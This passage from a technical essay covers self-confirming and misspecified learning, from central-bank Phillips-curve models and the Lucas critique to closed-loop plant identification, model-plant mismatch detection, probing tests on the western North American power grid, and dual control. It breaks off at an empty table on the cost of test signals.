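How often escapes happen depends on how fast the bank discounts old data. The mathematical results describe the limit in which each new observation gets almost no weight, where escapes are extremely rare and nearly always follow the same path. At more usual weights of 0.02 to 0.025, QuantEcon calculates that the exponential factor in the theory is only about 1.02, and simulated escapes are frequent. If the bank weighted all its data equally, escapes would gradually die out. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, the government used the same false model with a different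 estimator, and a government that escaped did so once and then stayed near zero inflation instead of going through repeated cycles.

### Did this happen to the Fed?

US inflation accelerated in the 1970s and fell sharply in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the Fed. Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha estimated a model of this kind on US data in 2006. According to Fudenberg and Levine's summary of the results, a self-confirming equilibrium explains neither the rise nor the fall. Sargent and his co-authors argue that the model can explain many details of both if the bank keeps revising a mistaken Phillips curve as data arrive.

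In Giorgio Primiceri's model, also published in 2006, the self-confirming equilibrium instead has low inflation. The 1970s were a long departure from it, because policymakers underestimated both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation. Both studies found that mistaken beliefs raised inflation. However, the Fed's beliefs could not be observed directly, so both studies inferred them from its decisions, assuming that the Fed did what was best given what it believed.

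Other explanations don't depend on chance patterns in the data. In one, academic economists used theory to work out that the trade-off was temporary, which the Fed's regressions could not show, and eventually persuaded policymakers. In another, from Menon's *Keeping up with the Curve* (2025), the public learns instead of the Fed. People suspect that policymakers' priorities are changing and infer the new priorities from what the Fed does.

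Sargent and Williams returned to the subject in 2025 to explain why the Fed waited until 2022 to raise interest rates aggressively, more than a year into the post-pandemic inflation. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces part of their argument. From Volcker onwards the Fed reacted strongly to inflation, so shocks to inflation faded quickly. In a small theoretical model, the share of an inflation shock that remains one period later falls from nearly 1 to about one half as the central bank's reaction gets stronger. A Fed that relied on a regression on the post-Volcker data would have attributed the quick fading to the economy rather than to its own policy, and would have expected the 2021 surge to fade without much action on its part.

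There is some direct evidence that officials held this view. Janet Yellen, a former Fed chair, said in 2019 that inflation had become much less persistent and that the Phillips curve had flattened. In the lecture's simulation, a policymaker who regularly updates their beliefs barely reacts in 2021, while one whose beliefs are frozen in 2000 raises the interest rate well above 4% before the real Fed had raised rates at all.

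The recommended and actual rates also have a correlation of 0.95 from 1991 to 2025, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the simulation starts each quarter from the actual previous rate and penalises large changes. The frozen-beliefs comparison is more informative because both simulated policymakers start from the same rates, but it shows only what a policymaker with frozen beliefs would have done. Sargent and Williams acknowledge that the slow response may instead have had fiscal causes.

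### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that a relation estimated under one policy may break down when the policy changes. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this *Lucas critique* with a peasant who can eat seed corn worth 1 unit or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes 1 unit in peacetime and all 4 in a war. War comes half the time, and only after planting. The peasant keeps an average of 1.5 units by planting, so he plants, and the ruler collects an average of 2.5.

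An econometrician looks at the records, sees that high taxes brought in 4 units and low taxes brought in 1, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant hears of the new policy and eats the seed, so revenue drops to zero.

The ruler and the central bank both assume that people will go on behaving as they did under the old policy. The ruler's error makes a bad policy look attractive, so the ruler tries it and learns from the revenue figures that the assumption was wrong. The bank never discovers its error, because the error makes a good policy look terrible and the bank never tries it. As with the tank, a pessimistic error can last longer than an optimistic one.

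However, pessimism about a new policy sometimes does less harm than optimism. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a policymaker who can stay with a familiar policy that yields 0 or try a new one that yields $+1$ or $-1$ each time. The policymaker's score is the share of time spent on the better policy, with later periods counting for less. A very impatient policymaker who wrongly expects the new policy to do worse never tries it and scores 0. With more patience (each period counts for 90% of the one before), a policymaker who expects an average of $-0.2$ when the truth is $+0.2$ scores 0.51. An equally patient optimist who expects $+0.2$ when the truth is $-0.2$ scores only 0.39, because learning the truth requires using the worse policy for a while. But a patient pessimist who expects $-0.5$ when the truth is $+0.5$ also scores 0.

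Even patient people may leave a belief untested if they rarely get to use what they would learn. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) takes its example from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person leapt into the river. Drowning counted as proof of guilt, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The belief that the river spares the innocent can last much longer than a belief that lightning strikes criminals, which young people could disprove by committing a few crimes. Only a false accuser would test the belief about the river, and accusations follow crimes, which the law keeps rare. By the same reasoning, a controller that explores sensibly may never correct its model of emergencies that its own policy makes rare.

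### When the data already contradict the model

The bank's line fitted its log perfectly. A learner can also get stuck on a model that fits badly, if every model it considers is wrong. Economists call such a set of models *misspecified*, and Esponda and Pouzo analyse the outcome with *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. The learner again acts optimally given its beliefs. But those beliefs only have to fit the resulting data as well as any model under consideration can:

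$$\hat\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_a\sigma(a)\,D_\theta(a)$$

Here $\sigma(a)$ is how often the learner takes action $a$, and $D_\theta(a)$ is the divergence between the truth and model $\theta$ for that action. The sum is the evidence rate against the model. It is zero in a self-confirming equilibrium but can be positive in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where it is only as low as the available models allow.

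Esponda and Pouzo's example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the true line is $42-4\times\text{price}$. The monopolist considers only lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between $-3$ and $-3.5$, which excludes the true one.

If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would be $40-3\times\text{price}$. This line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist would switch. If the monopolist always charged 10, revenue would be 20, but every best-fitting line would predict revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so the monopolist would switch back. The price therefore never settles. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 10 1/36 of the time and 2 otherwise. The best-fitting line is then $40-\tfrac{10}{3}\times\text{price}$, which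 predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, although actual revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price.

This error is easy to see in the log, where sales at the high price average 2 and the model predicts about 6.7. If sales scatter with a standard deviation of 1, as the monopolist assumes, each high-price period contributes about 10.9 nats of evidence against the model and each low-price period 0.22. The evidence rate is about 0.52 nats per period, so a likelihood-ratio test against the true averages would detect the error at the 5% level in about six periods. The monopolist never runs such a test; ordinary Bayesian updating compares the permitted lines only with each other, and Esponda and Pouzo assume that the learner never doubts the whole set.

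Sargent's bank makes a similarly visible error if it instead fits a line that predicts inflation from unemployment and then inverts it. With shocks of equal size, the inverted line is $U=25-2\pi$, and QuantEcon shows that the bank settles on 10% inflation. The inverted line implies that an extra point of inflation comes with two points less unemployment, but in the bank's own log the fall is one point.

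Misspecification doesn't always leave such traces. Esponda and Pouzo also describe an overconfident worker whose output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. The worker maximizes expected output minus half the square of effort, and so sets effort equal to the estimated return. Suppose the true return is 2 and the worker's ability is 1, but the worker is certain it is 2. When output is lower than expected, the worker blames a low return and makes less effort, and this continues until effort and the estimated return are both about 1.41. Predicted output is then $(2+1.41)\times1.41$ and actual average output is $(1+1.41)\times2$, both about 4.83. No test can find the error while the worker keeps to that effort. A few days of no effort would reveal it, since the worker's model predicts an output of 2.83 and the true average is 2.

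## An industrial plant modelled while its controller is running

The tank regulator kept its wrong model because its log contained no evidence against it. A factory's log often contains evidence about the plant, but an ordinary regression on that log can still give a wrong estimate, sometimes with the wrong sign, because the controller reacts to the same disturbances that move the plant's output.

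To model a plant, engineers would rather switch its controller off, vary the inputs at random and observe the response. They often can't, according to Automatic Control Linköping's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), because some plants are unstable without control and in many others switching it off costs too much. These plants usually record data around the clock anyway, for safety and performance monitoring, so engineers are tempted to build the model from those records.

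### A regression that finds the controller

Take a vessel heated by steam. Let $y$ be its temperature in degrees above target and $u$ the steam supply in units above normal. Each extra unit of steam raises the temperature by 2 degrees, and disturbances such as a warmer feed add $v$. The controller cuts the steam by half a unit for each degree above target, and an outside signal $r$, such as an operator's adjustment, is added to the result:

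$$y=2u+v,\qquad u=-0.5y+r$$

For simplicity, everything settles within one time step. An engineer who doesn't know the 2 tries to estimate it by regressing $y$ on $u$.

Suppose first that $r$ is always zero. A warm feed with $v=2$ would raise the temperature by 2 degrees, but the controller responds, and the vessel settles at $y=1$ with $u=-0.5$. A cold feed with $v=-2$ gives $y=-1$ and $u=0.5$. Every point in the log lies on the line $y=-2u$, so the regression returns a slope of $-2$ with a perfect fit. This line is the controller's rule, $u=-0.5y$, solved for $y$, so it contains no information about the plant. An engineer who relied on it to cool the vessel by hand would mistakenly add steam.

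More data of this kind would not help, but an outside signal does. Solving the two equations gives $u=0.5r-0.25v$ and $y=r+0.5v$. If $r$ and $v$ are independent with variances $R$ and $V$, the regression slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}=\frac{0.5R-0.125V}{0.25R+0.0625V}$$

With equal variances the slope is 1.2, and with $R$ ten times $V$ it is 1.90. The slope is a weighted average of the plant's $2$ and the controller's $-2$. The weight on $-2$ is the share of the input's variance that comes from disturbances, which is 20% in the first case and 2.4% in the second. Landau, Lozano and colleagues derive the general version for dynamic systems in *Adaptive Control* (2011), showing that the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller as the noise grows relative to the outside signal.

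The engineer can remove the bias by using $r$ as an *instrumental variable*, meaning a variable that moves the input but is unrelated to the disturbance. The estimate is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,r)}{\mathrm{Cov}(u,r)}=\frac{R}{0.5R}=2$$

This works for any ratio of $R$ to $V$, but a weak signal requires a long log. When $r$ and $v$ have equal variances, about 400 independent observations reduce the standard error to 0.1. If $r$ has a hundredth of the variance of $v$, it takes about 40,000. The signal also has to come from outside the loop. If an operator adds steam after seeing a cold feed arrive, $r$ depends on $v$ and the bias returns.

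### Disturbances that last

A likelihood-ratio test on data collected under a controller keeps its false-alarm guarantee if each action depends only on the recorded past. The vessel does not meet this condition, because the steam responds to the current temperature and so to the current disturbance. Most real loops have a delay between an input and its effect, but the delay alone removes the bias only if each disturbance is unrelated to earlier ones.

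Suppose steam acts one step later and half of each disturbance remains at the next step:

$$y_t=2u_{t-1}+v_t,\qquad v_t=0.5v_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad u_t=-0.25y_t+r_t$$

Here $e_t$ is fresh noise with variance 1. If $r is again zero and a disturbance raises the temperature by 1 degree, the controller cuts the steam by a quarter of a unit, which lowers the next temperature by half a degree. Half of the disturbance remains and raises the next temperature by half a degree, so the two effects cancel. Steam therefore seems to have no effect in the log, and regressing $y_t$ on $u_{t-1}$ gives a slope of 0. An outside signal with variance 0.05 raises the slope to 1, and one with variance 1 raises it to 1.90.

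The engineer can avoid this bias by modelling the disturbance along with the plant. The correct prediction is

$$\hat y_t=2u_{t-1}+0.5\,(y_{t-1}-2u_{t-2})$$

The term in brackets is the previous disturbance, which we can recover from the log by subtracting the effect of the steam. The only remaining error is $e_t$, which the controller can't have reacted to before it occurred. The *prediction-error method* fits the plant and noise models together by minimising such errors.

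If the noise model is wrong, some bias remains. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives its size at each frequency $\omega$, for a flexible plant model whose parameters are separate from those of the noise model:

$$|B(\omega)|^2=\frac{\lambda_0}{\Phi_u(\omega)}\cdot\frac{\Phi_u^e(\omega)}{\Phi_u(\omega)}\cdot|H_0(\omega)-H(\omega)|^2$$

$\Phi_u$ is the power of the input at that frequency and $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the fresh noise, so the first factor is small when the input is strong compared with the noise. The second factor is the share of the input's power that comes from the disturbance through feedback. In the last factor, $H_0$ describes how the true disturbance builds up from fresh noise, and $H$ is the engineer's model of $H_0$. Because the three factors are multiplied, one very small factor can keep the product small even when the other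 two are not.

Automatic Control Linköping's exercise uses 10,000 measurements from a closed loop whose true dynamics are known. A model of the right order but with no noise description is very different from the true system, while one with a suitable noise description is very close to it. Spectral analysis, which estimates the response frequency by frequency, produces a false peak near 1 radian per second. The uncertainty band around the peak is narrow because it reflects random scatter but not bias.

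Even with a correct noise model, the data may not distinguish a false steam effect from the true one. In the vessel without an outside signal, a model with a steam effect of $-2$ and a disturbance factor of $-0.5$ makes the same prediction as the true model, $0.25y_{t-2}$. Adding an outside signal with variance 0.05 makes the two predictions differ by $4r_{t-1}$. Evidence against the false model then grows by 0.4 nats per step, so a likelihood-ratio test would need about eight steps to reject it at the 5% level.

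A longer delay would also distinguish the two models. If steam took two steps to act, it could not affect the next reading, so the link between neighbouring readings would show how long disturbances last.

### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Enqvist sorts the methods for closed-loop data by the signals they use. The *direct* method applies the prediction-error method to $u$ and $y$ and ignores the feedback. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller or measure $r$, but does need a noise model flexible enough to describe the true disturbance. If the whole model is flexible enough and the data are informative, no other method is more accurate.

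The *indirect* method needs a record of $r$ and exact knowledge of the controller. It first estimates how $y$ responds to $r$, which is an ordinary regression problem because $r$ is independent of the disturbance. It then solves for the plant that would produce this response under the known controller. In the first version of the vessel, $y$ rises by 1 per unit of $r$, and a plant with gain $g$ would give $g/(1+0.5g)$. Setting this equal to 1 gives $g=2$.

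An error in the assumed controller carries over to the plant model. If the engineer assumes a controller gain of 0.4 when it is really 0.5, the same calculation gives 1.67. Enqvist warns that this can happen when a valve reaches its limit and the real controller stops following the formula.

The algebra can also produce a bad model when the formula is exact. Codrons, Anderson and Gevers (2002), in *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller*, studied controllers that are unstable or have an unstable inverse. When the controller is unstable, the most common form of the indirect method always produces a model that the controller would not stabilise, even though the same controller stabilises the real plant. This happens because two terms that cancel in the true loop no longer cancel once one of them contains an estimation error. Choosing a different pair of signals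 avoids the problem, unless the controller and its inverse are both unstable.

The *joint input-output* method treats $u$ and $y$ as two responses to $r$. In the vessel, one unit of $r$ raises $u$ by 0.5 and $y$ by 1, so the estimated effect of $u$ on $y$ is $1/0.5 = 2$. This is the same as the instrumental-variable estimate, and the engineer can compute it without knowing the controller. A *two-stage* version first predicts the input from $r$ and then regresses the output on that prediction. Both the indirect and the joint method work with a crude noise model, but their estimates usually vary more than the direct method's because they use only the part of the input that $r$ explains.

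Most of this theory describes what happens as the log grows without limit, but recent work also bounds the error for a log of a given length. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) covers systems whose next state is a weighted sum of known smooth functions of the state and input, with unknown weights, plus noise. If independent random inputs are added to the output of a stabilising controller, the bound on the least-squares error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so four times as much data halves the bound.

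*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses the injected signal as an instrumental variable when the feedback is unknown. In principle, this method can always recover the plant, but the signal's effects also return through the feedback loop and can make the equations nearly unsolvable. The error bound therefore assumes these equations are well conditioned.

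Instruments are less reliable if the plant is nonlinear. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the output from the outside signal. Under standard conditions, the estimate converges to the truth for linear plants whatever the noise spectrum, but a smaller, second-order bias remains for nonlinear ones.

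### When feedback improves the experiment

Engineers can still use closed-loop data. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977), in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, traced the confusion about this to the failure of some common methods. They showed that direct prediction-error methods give correct estimates in a number of feedback cases. As with the vessel, this requires a delay in the loop, a noise model that can match the true disturbance, and enough excitation. The estimates are not necessarily less accurate than those made without feedback, and the best possible input may require feedback.

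Feedback during the experiment has a particular advantage when the model will be used to design a controller. In *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) measured a model's quality by how much the resulting loop's output differs from that of the ideal loop. For controllers that depend smoothly on the plant and noise models, they found that the best experiment is closed-loop. For minimum-variance control, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal controller itself, which the engineer doesn't know yet.

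They therefore proposed a practical alternative in which the engineer collects part of the data without feedback, uses them to design a controller, runs the controller for the rest of the experiment and fits the final model to the later data. With enough data, this gives better control than running the whole experiment without feedback.

The proof assumes that the true system is among the candidate models and that the data can identify it, so it does not rule out the tank's self-confirming models. It also does not cover most controllers designed for a quadratic cost, such as the tank's.

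### Has the model gone stale?

Many refineries, chemical plants and paper mills use *model predictive control*. At each step the controller uses a model to predict future outputs, computes the best series of inputs and applies only the first. Badwe, Shah and colleagues note in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis* that engineers usually fit this model when they commission the plant. Equipment and operating conditions then change, but running new tests to refit the model disturbs production. Operators would like to know from routine data whether the model still fits and, if not, which part to re-estimate.

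The obvious test is to look for a pattern in the *residual*, the difference between the measured output and the model's prediction. If the model is right, the residual should be pure disturbance and unrelated to the input. That reasoning is sound without feedback, but in a closed loop it can give exactly the wrong answer. Suppose the vessel's model has the gain 2, and compare a plant that still has this gain with one whose true gain has risen to 3. Let $r$ and $v$ both have variance 1, and let everything settle within one step:

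| | True gain 2 (model right) | True gain 3 (model stale) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of residual with steam $u$ | −0.45 | 0 |
| Correlation of residual with outside signal $r$ | 0 | 0.45 |
| Variance of residual | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A test for correlation between the residual and the steam fails the correct model and passes the stale one. The correct model's residual is the disturbance, which is correlated with the steam because the controller has been cutting steam in response to it. In the stale model's residual, the effect of the extra gain happens to cancel that correlation. Testing the residual against the outside signal gives the right result for both models.

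If $r$ is zero, no residual test works here, because the controller forces $y=-2u$ and the residual $y-2u$ then equals $-4u$ whatever the true gain is. Badwe and colleagues derive the general version of this result and recommend using periods when the targets change. Their method estimates how the target drives each input, keeps only the part of the input due to the target, and tests the residual against that part.

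Faults in a model are also harder to locate when the plant has several inputs, because one controller computes them all from the same errors and they move together. Badwe and colleagues simulated a day of one-minute data from a plant with three inputs and three outputs, in which the model underestimated two of the first input's effects by half. The first output's residual had ordinary correlations of −0.63, 0.29 and −0.88 with the three inputs, so the strongest correlation was with the third input, whose model was correct. After they removed the influence of disturbances and of the other inputs, the correlations were 0.38, 0.05 and 0.075. Only the first was statistically significant, so engineers would need to re-test only the first input.

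Landau and colleagues apply a similar check to newly fitted models. If the prediction error is unrelated to the external excitation, the model accounts for everything in the output that depends on that excitation. They add that any such validation depends on the controller, because it checks how well the model predicts the closed loop with the controller that was running.

The last row of the table shows why the size of the errors is a poor guide to whether the model is stale. The residual's variance falls from 1.00 to 0.80 when the model goes stale, because the stronger plant response makes the controller's corrections more effective. A 20% fall in the variance of the disturbance would have the same effect with no change in the plant. Errors can also grow because of a change in either the plant or the disturbance. Olivier and Craig (2015), in *Development and application of a model-plant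 mismatch expression for linear time-invariant systems*, give an exact formula for the mismatch, but using it requires either known disturbances or a period without significant ones. They point out that a large unmeasured disturbance produces a large output error even if the model is perfect.

In *Performance monitoring of model-predictive controllers via model residual assessment*, Sun, Qin and colleagues compare the model's residuals with a benchmark estimated from the same closed-loop data. They use the fact that feedback doesn't alter the new part of each disturbance, because the controller can react to it only afterwards.

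A linear model of a real plant is never exactly right, so another approach is to measure the mismatch rather than test for it. *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch* (2025) learns a bound on the difference between a nonlinear plant and its linear model, for designing a controller that tolerates the mismatch. Other methods keep a set of models and discard those that the data contradict.

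### A simulated paper machine

In *Support Vector Machine Approach for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection*, Lu, Forbes and colleagues tried to distinguish changes in the plant from changes in the disturbance without any outside signal. They tested their approach on a simulated paper machine, in which a model predictive controller adjusts the flow of pulp to keep the weight of the paper constant.

The method estimates the plant and the noise separately in each two-hour window of data, moving the window forward five minutes at a time. It first fits a long regression of the output on past outputs and inputs to estimate how disturbances persist. It then filters this persistence out of both the input and the output and fits the plant model to the filtered data. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller or the form of the noise.

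These estimates vary widely when they come from routine data, so a difference from the controller's model is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues compare new estimates with earlier ones from a period when the model was good. A *one-class support vector machine*, an algorithm that draws a boundary around a set of points, learns the normal range of the plant estimates, and a second one learns the normal range of the noise estimates. The method raises an alarm only if 95% of the windows from the past two hours fall outside the boundary.

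The simulation ran for 15 hours with a constant target, and the first three hours were the training data. After seven hours the researchers changed the disturbance from one that tended to alternate in sign to one that persisted, and after 11 hours they doubled the plant's gain. The noise score fell after the first change while the plant score stayed normal, and the plant score fell after the second change. An operator would therefore have known not to re-test the plant after seven hours, even though the paper's weight had become visibly more variable.

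A larger simulation had three inputs and three outputs, with six links between them. Changing one disturbance, and later doubling the gains of two of the links, lowered only the scores for the altered parts.

The evidence is still limited, because a doubled gain is a large fault and each simulation is a single run. The results don't establish how often the method would miss a smaller fault or raise a false alarm. Three hours of training contain only 13 overlapping windows, so the researchers generated extra artificial estimates and widened their spread by a factor they had to choose. Under the alarm rule, a change in the plant can trigger an alarm only after nearly two hours.

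The method works without an outside signal only if the controller is complicated enough or the delay is long enough. In the first simulation, the delay was 17 samples, or 85 seconds. A controller with active limits on its inputs is nonlinear, which also helps to separate its behaviour from the plant's. *Detection of model-plant mismatch in closed-loop control system* (2017) reports a similar restriction for a different index, which needs either a simple disturbance or a long delay. Lu and colleagues add that if an input has only a weak effect on the output, uncertainty in its estimated gain can easily hide a real change.

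*Model-Plant Mismatch Detection for Cross-directional Processes*, the group's follow-up, tests the method on a detailed paper-machine simulator from Honeywell, in which 74 actuators control the weight of the sheet across its width and measurements are taken at 222 points. A conventional index based on the output's variance began to fall as soon as the disturbance changed, more than six hours before anything was wrong with the model. The separate scores again identified the actual cause of each change. The researchers say they still need to test the method on data from a real paper machine.

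## Test signals in the western North American power grid

The steam vessel's log contained information about the plant only when an outside signal moved the steam. Engineers inject such a signal into the Western Interconnection, the power grid that runs from western Canada to the south-western United States. These tests became annual after a 1996 blackout that the standard simulation model failed to reproduce.

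All the generators in this grid turn at the same average speed, but a sudden change makes distant groups of them swing against each other. Power then surges back and forth along the lines between them, usually once every one to ten seconds. Each pattern of swings is a *mode*, and its *damping ratio* measures how quickly the swings die out. *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021), published by WECC, the council that oversees the grid's reliability, treats 10% or more as safe and less than 3% as very low. Dividing one by the ratio gives the approximate number of swings before the oscillation disappears, which is about ten at 10% and 33 at 3%. If the ratio is negative, the swings grow.

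### The outage of August 10, 1996

On that Saturday afternoon, the Pacific Northwest was importing a lot of power from Canada and sending a lot to California. At 15:42 a line carrying 1,300 megawatts (MW) sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, and voltages fell. Five minutes later another line sagged into a tree, and thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to disconnect because their protection equipment malfunctioned. The northern and southern parts of the grid started to swing against each other with almost no damping, and then the swings grew. Just over a minute later the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

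This account comes from *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999). The three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that operates much of the Northwest's transmission. They fed the same sequence of events into the simulation model that the region's utilities used for planning and operation. In the simulation, the swings died out and the voltages did not decay. The frequency dip after the McNary failures was 60% as deep as the recorded one.

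The standard model left out or simplified several automatic controls. For example, it omitted the system that raised output at other dams to replace McNary's, which put more stress on the lines. It also assumed that large steam plants would respond quickly to a drop in frequency, and it oversimplified both the voltage controls at the dams and the controls of the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from Oregon to southern California. Correcting all this still left too much damping. Kosterev and colleagues therefore changed the model of electricity demand as well, adding motors to represent air conditioners and irrigation pumps. The result was close to the recordings:

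| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated, after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| Other dams raise output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

This is weaker evidence for the new model than it looks, because the engineers had adjusted the model to fit the same event. Engineers at another company, Powertech Labs, got a similar match with different changes and no motors. NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a white paper from the organisation that sets North American reliability standards, therefore recommends seeking the best match across many system conditions instead of imitating one response.

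NERC also notes that a pessimistic model leads to overly cautious operation and unused capacity, while an optimistic one can lead to unsafe operation and blackouts, as in 1996, when millions of people lost electricity. The tank regulator had the same asymmetry, in that only the optimistic errors came to light.

### A large pulse and a small signal

The larger of the two standard tests uses a huge resistor at BPA's Chief Joseph substation. *Bonneville power administration 1400-MW braking resistor* (Shelto, Winkelman and colleagues, 1975) describes the resistor's original purpose, which is to stabilise the grid after faults by absorbing power. For a test, operators connect it for half a second. This makes the grid ring as a hammer blow makes a steel structure ring, and engineers estimate the grid's modes from the next few tens of seconds of data.

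The smaller test varies the power on the Pacific DC Intertie. *WECC Dynamic Probing Tests* (Trudnowski, Pierre and colleagues, 2008) describes variations of 10 to 20 MW up and down for 20 to 40 minutes, and short bursts of 125 MW. *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests* reports that the 20 MW signal roughly doubles the grid's natural noise and hardly interferes with operation.

Such a small signal works because engineers know exactly what they sent. Pierre, Zhou and colleagues built it from many sine waves in the frequency range of the modes (*Probing Signal Design for Power System Identification*, 2010). The pattern lasts a little over two minutes and repeats up to 15 times. Averaging 15 cycles leaves the grid's response to the signal unchanged but cuts the power of unrelated noise to a fifteenth. The designers also shift the sine waves relative to each other so that their peaks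 rarely coincide, which fits more energy into the same 20 MW limit.

Customers switch equipment on and off all the time, and these random changes excite the modes even without a test signal. WECC's analysts use records of the resulting swings, called *ambient* records, but they need several minutes of data for each estimate, and the estimates scatter. Trudnowski and colleagues found that the estimates were often too inaccurate, and much better during probing. A known input also lets engineers measure cause and effect, such as how far a given change on the DC line moves the frequency elsewhere. Engineers can't do this with ambient records, because nobody has recorded the millions of small changes in demand that caused the swings.

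BPA has run tests every year since 1999. Its *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) scheduled one day of testing in June, when the rivers are high and dams supply much of the power, and one in September, when thermal plants dominate. Each main test consists of a few minutes of ambient recording, 20 minutes of the 20 MW signal and one pulse from the brake.

According to Trudnowski's *Thirty Years after 1996* (2026), engineers in 1996 knew of two north–south modes in the grid and suspected that the slower one was more troublesome. They now know that the faster one is, and they have since found an east–west mode.

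But a test signal provides little information about modes that it barely excites. The signal on the DC line mainly excites the faster north–south mode. In 2021 WECC still classed the modes around British Columbia as "not understood", and recommended more sensors there and field tests designed to excite those modes.

The grid also changes between tests. Trudnowski reports that damping problems have eased since about 2015, as solar power in southern California changed the flows between north and south. Chakraborty, Jain and Seo (2022), in *A Review of Active Probing-based System Identification Techniques*, expect engineers to have to update their models much more often as wind and solar output fluctuates and as electric vehicles, rooftop panels and smart appliances spread. Models of the new devices are often unknown or proprietary, but engineers can use test signals to build models from measurements.

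Separate rules cover individual power plants. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), WECC responded to the 1996 outage by requiring baseline performance tests of western plants, with updates every five years. The results are used directly to check the grid model. NERC's 2010 paper proposed adding periodic validation to its national standards. Trudnowski cites one of those standards, MOD-026-02, as an example of today's more careful modelling.

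### Predicting what a new controller will do

In the 1970s, engineers tried to damp the north–south swings by automatically varying the power on the DC line. Their controller used only local measurements. It damped the intended mode but destabilised another, and they eventually switched it off.

*PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) describes a second attempt that relied on test signals. The new controller changes the DC power in proportion to the difference in frequency between two distant places. Before letting it act, the engineers varied the DC power themselves and measured how that difference responded at each frequency. They could then multiply the measured response by the proposed gain to get the effect of a full trip around the feedback loop, and use the result to calculate whether the controller would add or remove damping.

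Nearly 100 such measurements since 2009 all indicated that the controller would add damping to every mode between 0.1 and 1 Hz. The team closed the loop only after this, in tests from 2016 to 2018 that ended with a month of unattended operation. The controller reduced the swings as intended, although it could slightly amplify oscillations forced on the grid at 3 to 5 Hz. According to Trudnowski, it is not currently operating.

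Records of normal operation could not have supported this prediction, because power on the DC line had never varied the way the new controller would vary it. The test signal provided data on this off-policy action at a small, harmless size.

### Dual control and persistent excitation

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named the general problem *dual control* in 1960. Every action affects both the state and what the controller will learn. Rantzer, in *Dual Control Revisited*, sums up Feldbaum's principle as "Control should be probing as well as directing".

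One of Rantzer's examples is an antenna that has to point at a target. The signal's strength depends on the size of the pointing error but not on its direction, so a controller that only directs has no basis for choosing between left and right. A dual controller turns the antenna a little, which may weaken the signal, and uses the change in strength to work out which way to turn.

A computer can in principle find the best dual controller by treating the controller's beliefs as part of the state. It then searches for the policy with the lowest total cost, accounting for how each action changes both the physical system and the beliefs. This computation quickly becomes impractical. In one published example with three candidate models and only three permitted inputs, it took 7.5 hours. Most engineers therefore add a simpler test signal and check that it provides enough information.

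The usual criterion is *persistent excitation*. For a model of the form $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t$, it requires a window length $N$ and a positive number $\alpha$ such that, in every window of $N$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{k+N}(p\,x_t+q\,u_t)^2\ \ge\ \alpha\quad\text{for all } p,q \text{ with } p^2+q^2=1$$

This condition means that no fixed combination of state and action may stay at zero. The tank regulator violates it because it always applies $u=-0.4x$, which keeps $0.4x+u$ at zero. An estimator can therefore raise $b$ by any amount and $a$ by 0.4 times as much without changing any prediction. The wrong model differs from the true one in this way, with $b$ too low by 0.632 and $a$ too low by 0.253.

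If the controller adds a random signal $e_t$ to each correction, then $0.4x_t+u_t=e_t$, and the missing information accumulates at a rate set by the signal's variance. Rantzer uses a graded version of the condition, called an *excitation level*. In Rantzer's main theorem, a higher excitation level lets an adaptive controller remain stable despite larger effects that its model leaves out.

### What a test signal costs

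The tank is simple enough to work out the full price of probing. Let the signal $e_t$ have mean zero and variance $s^2$. The true next state is $0.6x_t+e_t+w_t$, but the wrong model predicts an average of $0.6x_t+0.368e_t$. The two averages differ by $0.632e_t$, so the evidence rate is

$$\tfrac12(0.632)^2s^2\approx0.2s^2\ \text{nats per step}$$

An alarm at $\log20$, or 3.0 nats, takes about $15/s^2$ steps.

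The signal increases the variance of the state to $1.5625(1+s^2)$, which adds $1.81s^2$ to the running cost. The signal is also itself a correction, which adds another $s^2$. Together, these add about $2.8s^2$ per step to the cost of 1.81 without probing.

| Size of signal, $s$ | Steps to alarm | Extra running cost | Total extra cost by the alarm | Steps with a deviation above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
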